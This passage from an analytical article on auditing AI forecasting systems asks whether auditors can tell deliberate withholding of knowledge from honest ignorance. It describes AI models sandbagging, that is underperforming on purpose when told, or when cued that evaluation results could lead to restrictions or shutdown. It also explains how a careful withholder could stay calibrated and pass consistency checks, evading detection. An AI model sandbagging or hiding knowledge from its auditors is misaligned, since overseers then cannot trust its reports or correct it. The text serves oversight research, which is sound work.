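Wang and colleagues isolated the effect of search by having each model answer the same questions with and without it. Search improved the Brier scores of all eight models. The score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 0.209 to 0.173, and that of Claude Opus 5.5 from 0.202 to 0.181. An archive of pages captured before the forecast date provided about four fifths of the benefit, so leaks from the live web can explain little of it. The tools also blocked prediction-market sites, which kept the models from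 looking up market prices.

Wang and colleagues report a different measure of calibration, the average gap between stated probabilities and event frequencies. It was 5.8 percentage points for Astra and 11 for Opus 5.5. REL averages the squares of such gaps, so it must be at least 0.003 for Astra and 0.012 for Opus 5.5. If both values were at these minimums, the difference in calibration would explain the whole difference between the models' Brier scores, and Opus 5.5 would have about as much resolution as Astra. This is only a possibility, because the true REL values could be higher and Astra declined some political questions.

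A model can also get resolution from other forecasters. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, gave Opus 4.6 the price history of 100 Polymarket questions but no web search. They tried five ways of combining several calls to the model, such as averaging separate forecasts or holding a debate. RES ranged from 0.094 to 0.112, about three times what the Opus model achieved from the question text alone in Li and colleagues' study. However, the two studies used different questions, and with only 100 questions, luck adds about 0.02 to RES. None of the five methods beat the market's Brier score of 0.152, so most of the resolution may have come from the prices.

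### Scores for the leading systems

The results that put AI systems level with the best human forecasters measure overall accuracy. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) notes that ForecastBench focuses on accuracy more than calibration. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), which describes a system its developers call indistinguishable from superforecasters, judges performance by the Brier score. An overall Brier score does not show a system's resolution, but anyone with the individual forecasts and outcomes could calculate it.

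Bhaskara and colleagues list Murphy's terms for four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but their table should not be used as evidence of how well the models forecast, because it measures how well they recalled past events. The terms also don't match the reported Brier scores. For Opus 4.7 they give a score of 0.218, while the table reports 0.102.

### What training for forecasting changes

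*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained directly on about 52,000 forecasting questions made from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. The model had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. Training improved both accuracy and calibration, but those two measures do not separate REL from RES.

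Rewarding only correct answers made calibration worse, since the stated probability had no effect on the reward. Rewarding only a version of the Brier score discouraged the model from exploring answers to hard questions, apparently because small improvements on those questions add little reward. Under this score, a model that reports its true chance c of being right expects a reward of c², so improving that chance from 2% to 5% adds only about 0.002, while a reward for accuracy adds 0.03. Chandak and colleagues therefore combined the two rewards.

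*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that training with proper scoring rules improved both calibration and discrimination when models judged scientific hypotheses. In an unfamiliar field, only the improvement in calibration carried over. The models had learned to use the probability scale but lacked the information needed to rank the new hypotheses. If the same holds for world events, an auditor who finds good calibration on economic questions can't assume good resolution on elections.

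Changes made after training can also affect the two terms differently. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) points out that standard recalibration cannot improve how a model ranks questions, because it never reverses their order. The paper's calibrator, which learns from human forecasts, also improved the ranking and outperformed the forecasting model that Chandak and colleagues trained. *CHAIN* (2026) tested a new inference method with three language models on eight datasets and reports REL and RES separately. Both improved compared with asking the models directly, and average resolution rose by about two thirds.

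## Can an auditor tell withheld knowledge from ignorance?

If a forecaster withholds knowledge but stays calibrated, its forecasts and their outcomes can't show that it knew more, because an honest forecaster with less information could have produced the same record. To tell the two apart, an auditor needs further evidence. This might come from the same system under other conditions, from questions where it may have a reason to make its forecasts less informative, or from its behaviour outside its stated forecasts.

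### Why the record is not enough

In the 1,000-question record, the blunted forecaster announced 60% for the 400 questions that she privately put at 90% or 30%, and 10% for the other 600.

Suppose a second forecaster sees only a card for each question, red for those 400 and blue for the other 600. She has learned from long experience that 60% of red events and 10% of blue events happen. She honestly reports 60% and 10%, so her record is the same as the blunted forecaster's.

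The same construction works for any calibrated record. If the events in each group happen at the announced rate p, a forecaster who knows only which group a question belongs to should believe p and, if honest, report p. Any test that uses only forecasts and outcomes must flag her exactly as often as it flags the forecaster who knew more and pooled. If it flags 80% of those who pooled, it also flags 80% of the honest ones. More questions don't help, so an auditor who started out thinking the two were equally likely should still think so after a million forecasts.

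An auditor can also learn little from the record about how much a forecaster might be hiding. The blunted forecaster's RES is 0.060 and UNC is 0.21. Her record could come from someone who hid nothing, or from the candid forecaster, who would have hidden 0.036. It could also come from someone who knew every outcome, picked 240 events that would happen and 160 that would not, and called them all 60%, which would have hidden 0.150. Jain and Perchet work out which calibrated records an expert can produce from given information. The auditor has to infer the information from the record, and that problem has no single answer.

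An auditor can sometimes rule out ignorance by knowing what information the forecaster must have had. In Jain and Perchet's weather example, the coarse forecaster says 60% or 40%, although anyone who remembers yesterday's weather could say 80% or 20%. An honest forecaster with that record would have to be unaware of yesterday's weather, and it is hard to believe that a weather service would be. An auditor rarely knows so precisely what a forecaster must have known about an election or a war.

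### The same system under different conditions

A rival's better forecasts show that information was available, but not that the audited system had it. Better forecasts from the system itself are stronger evidence that it had the information. To look for these, the auditor can ask it the same questions in separate sessions and change only what the prompt says about the questions' purpose or consequences.

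*Propensities Please* (2026) uses this design to study sandbagging, or deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Language models answer data-analysis questions in two versions, one with only the task and one that begins with a note. The note presents the question as part of a dangerous-capability evaluation and warns that models with high scores will undergo a procedure that significantly affects their capabilities. For forecasts, the note could instead warn that accurate answers will lead to restrictions on the system, or promise a reward for accuracy.

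Suppose a system forecasts 60% or 10% with the warning, and 90%, 30% or 10% without it. Its RES is 0.060 with the warning and 0.096 without it. Both sets of forecasts cover the same questions, so neither the base rate nor the difficulty of the events can explain the gap. The auditor can also run the added-information test, using the forecasts made without the warning as the rival forecasts, since they split the 60% group into 90% and 30%. By the sample-size formula for comparing a forecaster with a market, about 110 questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the gap in Brier scores.

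Smaller gaps can arise without withholding, because a language model's answer depends partly on chance and a second answer often adds information to the first. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging ten runs of the same GPT-5.1 forecasting system lowered its Brier score by 6.6%. An auditor should therefore run each version of the prompt several times and check whether forecasts from the other version add more information than a repeat of the same version does.

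The note's wording can also affect the system's answers for reasons unrelated to its meaning. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) found that irrelevant details in a prompt asking for the probabilities of different stock returns could make the answers ten times less coherent. A good control is a note of similar length and tone that gives the system no reason to do badly. If RES falls just as much with that note, the warning is probably not the cause.

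The system also needs the same evidence and the same amount of computation in each version. If a warning leads it to search less, its forecasts may get worse because it never found the information, rather than because it hid it.

A comparison that finds no gap between versions of the prompt proves little. Training that taught a system to give middling answers will affect its forecasts under every version, and so will a developer's cap on extreme forecasts. A system that deliberately withholds knowledge could also guess that the plain version is part of a test and withhold there too.

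### Questions chosen in advance

A forecaster may have a reason to withhold what it knows on only a few questions, such as those about its developer's business or about rules that would restrict its own use. An average over many questions can easily hide such withholding.

Suppose the candid forecaster reports 10% on ten of the questions that she privately puts at 90%, and nine of those ten events happen. Her honest forecasts would have added 0.9 points to her total Brier score, but her false ones add 7.3. Over 1,000 questions, this raises her average Brier score only from 0.114 to 0.120.

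Her calibration also barely changes. Her 10% group now has 610 questions and 69 events, compared with an expected 61. The standard deviation of that count is about 7.4, so the excess is about one standard deviation and could easily be luck. Her REL is only 0.0001.

But if the auditor had listed those ten questions as a separate group, the problem would have been obvious. If each event had an independent 10% chance, nine or more would happen in about one in 100 million such groups.

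The auditor has to choose the groups before the outcomes are known. Even an honest forecaster's 600 questions at 10% include 60 events that happened, and anyone could pick ten of them afterwards and claim to have found a pattern. Checking more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor checks 20 groups of ten questions, all with honest forecasts of 10%, there is a 23% chance that at least one group will have four or more events. Linked questions can also mislead the auditor, because a single surprise may decide all ten questions about the same war.

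A careful forecaster would leave less evidence. Suppose she chooses 40 sensitive questions, privately puts half at 90% and half at 10%, and reports 50% for all of them. Twenty of the events happen, so she is perfectly calibrated on them. Her overall Brier score is again 0.120. The only sign of withholding is that her resolution on the sensitive questions is zero, when her private forecasts would have given her 0.16.

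Zero resolution could also mean that the forecaster knows nothing about those subjects. Governments keep military plans secret, and a developer may have removed dangerous material from a model's training text. The auditor can partly allow for this by adding a matched group of questions, such as the same questions about a different company or country. If the system has a RES of 0.15 on mergers between other technology firms but zero on mergers involving its developer, ignorance is a less plausible explanation. It is even less plausible if resolution rises above zero when the prompt gives the system a reason to be accurate.

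### Actions, other outputs and internal states

If a system has information that its forecasts don't reveal, that information may affect its other actions. Suppose it forecasts 60% on each of 400 questions and can also trade on a market where every contract costs 60 cents. It buys contracts on 200 of the events and bets against the other 200. If 180 of the first 200 events happen and only 60 of the others do, its trades contain information that its forecasts left out.

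*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) turns this idea into a general test by comparing two statistical models of the outcome, one using only the stated probability and the other also using the agent's action. If a rational agent's stated probability is its real belief, its action should not improve the prediction. If the action does improve it, the agent must "know more than they say".

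The auditor has to rule out other explanations for the action. If the contracts had different prices, the system could trade on the prices, which are public and help predict outcomes. Stakes can also affect the action, as when a person insures against an unlikely fire because the loss would be enormous. The auditor should keep prices and stakes the same for every question, or include them in both statistical models. As in the added-information test, the auditor should recalibrate the stated probabilities first.

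Some mismatch between words and actions is normal. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) infers a model's underlying belief about each case from many different responses, then measures how much of that belief's predictive performance a single stated probability retains. It retains over 90% for the best models but much less for weak models, whose beliefs are also less coherently related to their actions. A large mismatch is therefore more suspicious in a strong model than in a weak one, which may just be bad at expressing probabilities.

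A language model also assigns a probability to each word or part of a word as it writes, and an auditor who can see these probabilities can compare them with the stated forecast. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) records both a stated confidence and the average probability of the words in the answer. Word probabilities measure the model's confidence in its text, which may differ from its confidence that the event will happen. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" as a direct answer is easier to interpret, and Yuan and colleagues use it as their trained model's forecast.

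An auditor with full access can also examine the network's internal states, which are long lists of numbers that change as it processes a question. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts something, such as the outcome, from those numbers. For factual questions, such methods have found knowledge that models don't express. *Inside-Out* (2025) scored possible answers from the internal states of three language models and ranked them more accurately than any score based on the models' outputs, with an average relative gap of 40%. The gap may be smaller for forecasts, because a model can have read a fact many times in training but can't have read the outcome of a future election.

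The main danger with a probe is that it may do the forecasting itself. The audited system's internal states contain much of the question's content. If questions about whether large institutions will act within three months usually resolve "no", a probe trained on past outcomes could learn that pattern even if the system never had. The auditor would then wrongly conclude that the system was hiding a forecast that the probe had made.

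*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) has useful safeguards for a related problem, predicting whether an AI agent will fail at a task. It uses a linear probe, which has little capacity to make new predictions of its own. It keeps all attempts at the same task on one side of the train-test split, so the probe is never tested on a task it was trained on. It also runs the probe on random noise and on shuffled outcomes, where any apparent success would reveal a fault in the method.

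The choice of baseline can change the result. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used internal states to predict whether a model would answer correctly. Early in the model's reasoning, these states added little to predictions across different questions once the baseline included each question's difficulty, but they could help separate right from wrong answers to the same question. For forecasts, the baseline should include the stated probability, the topic and any available reference forecast. If a probe improves on this baseline for new questions, the system's internal states probably held information that its forecast didn't use. The auditor still wouldn't know whether the system had withheld that information or failed to use it.

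### Consistency checks

All of the tests above need outcomes, so they are of little use now for questions that resolve in 2040. Consistency checks can be run immediately, because they compare a system's forecasts with one another. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) proposed ten. In the simplest, the auditor asks for the probabilities of an event and its opposite, which should add up to 100%.

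Their main measure of inconsistency is based on arbitrage, a set of trades that makes a profit whatever happens. A trader treats the forecaster's probabilities as opening prices and may change them. If she moves the price of an event from F to p, she gains

log(p/F) if the event happens, and log((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't.

The violation is the largest total profit that a trader can guarantee across all the related questions. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite. The trader moves the prices to about 45% and 55%, and makes about 0.01 whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues set the limit at 0.01, so a set of forecasts fails the check if its violation is at least that large.

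Among forecasters built on eight language models and tested on two sets of questions with known outcomes, the more consistent ones tended to have better Brier scores, but the strength of the relationship varied greatly between checks. It was strongest for COND, a check that the probability of P times the probability of Q given P equals the probability of both. Violations of COND had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For the simpler check that the probabilities of P and not-P add up to 1, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions more consistent forecasters tended to be somewhat less accurate.

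Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be better at both tasks, and they tested only a few forecasters. They also tried to improve a forecaster by replacing its probabilities with the trader's. This made the forecasts more consistent on the enforced checks, but it did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

Research since that paper appeared in December 2024 has mostly supported the link between consistency and accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar measured the guaranteed profit from betting against 15 models' forecasts of next-day stock returns. The profit ranged from 0.2% to 20% of the amount staked, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by profit and by Brier score had a correlation of 0.91. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Chandak and colleagues found that training on forecast outcomes also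 reduced arbitrage violations, although the training didn't target consistency.

Yuan and colleagues improved both consistency and accuracy. For each question, they generated related ones and had a GPT-5.1 system forecast them all. They then trained a smaller model to revise the forecasts using the reasoning behind them. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and inconsistency fell by 82–90%. Moving the original forecasts to the nearest consistent numbers improved the score by only 2.8%. Asking a language model without special training to reconcile the forecasts removed the measured inconsistencies but made the score 4.0% worse.

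Without the written reasoning, the smaller model's gain fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. The reasoning therefore contained information about outcomes that the stated probabilities lacked, although nothing in the study suggests that GPT-5.1 was withholding knowledge. Finding extra information in a system's written reasoning is thus not enough reason to suspect the system of withholding.

A forecaster can pass many consistency checks while knowing nothing. Paleka and colleagues mention that a constant forecast of 50% passes three of their ten checks, but it passes seven. The table shows how that forecaster does on all ten, along with another ignorant one that gives 50% to each basic event but treats events with no logical connection as independent coin tosses. F is the stated probability.

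| Check | Requirement | Constant 50% | Independent coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEGATION | F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | Passes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 |
| PARAPHRASE | F(P) = F(Q) if P and Q mean the same | Passes | 0.5 = 0.5 |
| CONSEQUENCE | F(P) ≤ F(Q) if P implies Q | Passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.5 |
| ANDOR | F(P) + F(Q) = F(P or Q) + F(P and Q) | Passes | 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.75 + 0.25 |
| AND | F(P and Q) is no higher than F(P) or F(Q), and no lower than 0 or F(P) + F(Q) − 1 | Passes | 0 ≤ 0.25 ≤ 0.5 |
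| OR | F(P or Q) is no lower than F(P) or F(Q), and no higher than 1 or F(P) + F(Q) | Passes | 0.5 ≤ 0.75 ≤ 1 |
| BUT | F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | Fails: 0.5 is not 1 | 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25 |
| COND | F(P) × F(Q given P) = F(P and Q) | Fails: 0.25 is not 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 |
| CONDCOND | F(P) × F(Q given P) × F(R given P and Q) = F(P, Q and R) | Fails: 0.125 is not 0.5 | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 |
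| EXPEVIDENCE | F(P) = F(P given Q) × F(Q) + F(P given not Q) × (1 − F(Q)) | Passes | 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.25 |

The constant forecaster fails COND with a violation of 0.069, almost seven times the limit. The coin forecaster passes every test, although she knows no more about the world than the constant forecaster does.

The ten requirements are all rules of probability, so anyone whose numbers come from a single probability distribution will satisfy them, however uninformative that distribution is. A well-informed forecaster could deliberately ignore half of her evidence, work out every answer from the other half and pass all ten checks. Her forecasts would be coherent and calibrated but coarse. Andrews and Sarkar point out that even a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is coherent.

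The checks can still catch a forecaster who withholds knowledge carelessly. Suppose the blunted forecaster says 60% whenever she believes 90% or 30%, but reports 10% honestly. If she believes an event is 90% likely, she says 60% for the event and 10% for its opposite. These add up to 70% instead of 100%, a violation of 0.13, and the auditor can infer the 90% from her second answer. To avoid this, she would have to adjust her answers to every related question the auditor might ask.

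But an auditor can't treat every inconsistency as a sign of withholding, because candid systems are often inconsistent too. In Paleka and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites more than half the time. Newer models may do better on simple checks. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most of the models tested on two of them. As systems become more consistent, an auditor will learn more from a failure and less from a pass, especially if developers start training for consistency directly.

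### Deliberate underperformance in language models

Several studies show that language models can do worse on purpose. In some early experiments, researchers told them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes one that required wrong answers to questions on dangerous subjects. In another, a model had the goal of advancing mathematics and learned that its developers wouldn't deploy it if it got more than 50% of its answers right. It did worse than it did without that information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of an evaluation can be enough to make models underperform without any training in deception.

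These results show that models can sandbag when a prompt gives them a reason to, but not how often they do so in ordinary use. Sandbagging has also proved hard to detect. In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors couldn't reliably distinguish harmless models from ones that a rival team had trained to underperform.

One approach is to look for scores too low to be explained by ignorance. On a multiple-choice test with ten options, someone who knows nothing should get about 10% right. A much lower score suggests the person knew the answers and avoided them. Clinicians use this reasoning to detect patients who fake memory problems.

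Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tried this with three small language models on 500 questions in each of four subjects. When the models were told to underperform, the lowest score in any subject was 15.6%, above the 10% expected from guessing. Two of the models mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, did worse mainly by favouring two of the ten answer positions, E and F, which made up 58% of its answers. As a result, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points on physics questions whose correct answer was E.

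When Cacioli asked the two models that had ignored the instruction to choose the least likely option, they avoided correct answers, and their scores fell as low as 2.4%. So at least some small models can find the right answer and avoid it, but telling them to "underperform" didn't make them do so. Larger models may behave differently. Cacioli suggests looking instead for unusual patterns in the positions of the answers a model chooses, but *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) warns that a sophisticated model could imitate a weaker one's pattern as well as its accuracy.

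For forecasts, the below-chance method would add little even if it worked, because RES is already as high for a forecaster who is always wrong as for one who is always right. Llama-3-8B's behavior is more like choosing probabilities without regard to the question, which destroys resolution and produces a record that looks like an ignorant forecaster's.

Another approach is to model how a sandbagger and an incompetent system would each behave, then see which model fits the scores better. Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, simulate an agent that takes 50 tests, where a higher score means a more dangerous answer. If its total reaches a limit, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. Otherwise it can act freely for a further period. An agent that wants to do dangerous things therefore does best by holding back during the tests. The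 statistical test compares this strategy with always giving the safest kind of answer, which represents honest incompetence.

With a lenient limit of 500 points, the test separated the two agents almost perfectly. With a strict limit of 100 points, it was almost useless, even when the later period of freedom was only twice as long as the evaluation. A strict limit forces the sandbagger to play safe nearly all the time, so its scores look like the incompetent agent's. Dyer and colleagues suggest that evaluators could make sandbagging easier to detect by hiding from the agent how strict the limit is or how much freedom it might get afterwards.

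The method depends on knowing how an incompetent agent would behave. In a forecasting audit, honest ignorance can take many forms, and for any calibrated way of withholding knowledge, one of those forms would produce exactly the same record. Dyer and colleagues also note that a capable agent might foresee their test and sandbag in a way the test wouldn't detect.

If auditors can modify the system, they can also make small random changes to the numbers that determine its behaviour. Dyer and colleagues describe earlier research which found that this can improve the scores of models that are sandbagging, although it would normally be expected to make a model worse. The changes presumably disrupt the underperformance more than the underlying ability. That research, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024), included experiments with multiple-choice questions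 and school mathematics. An auditor could try the same with forecasts and check whether RES rises.

Asking a system whether it sandbags is unreliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) put 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to five models with no known sandbagging behaviour. Three models answered every question correctly, but Llama-3.3-70B falsely reported sandbagging in three answers and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B did so in six.

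None of these sandbagging studies tested forecasts of real future events. They used tasks such as exam questions, mathematics, data analysis and programming, or simulated agents. Researchers know the right answer to an exam question and can often show that a model is able to give it, for example by asking again without the instruction to fail. Sandbagging would be harder to spot in a forecast of 60%, because neither outcome of the event would show that the forecast was wrong.
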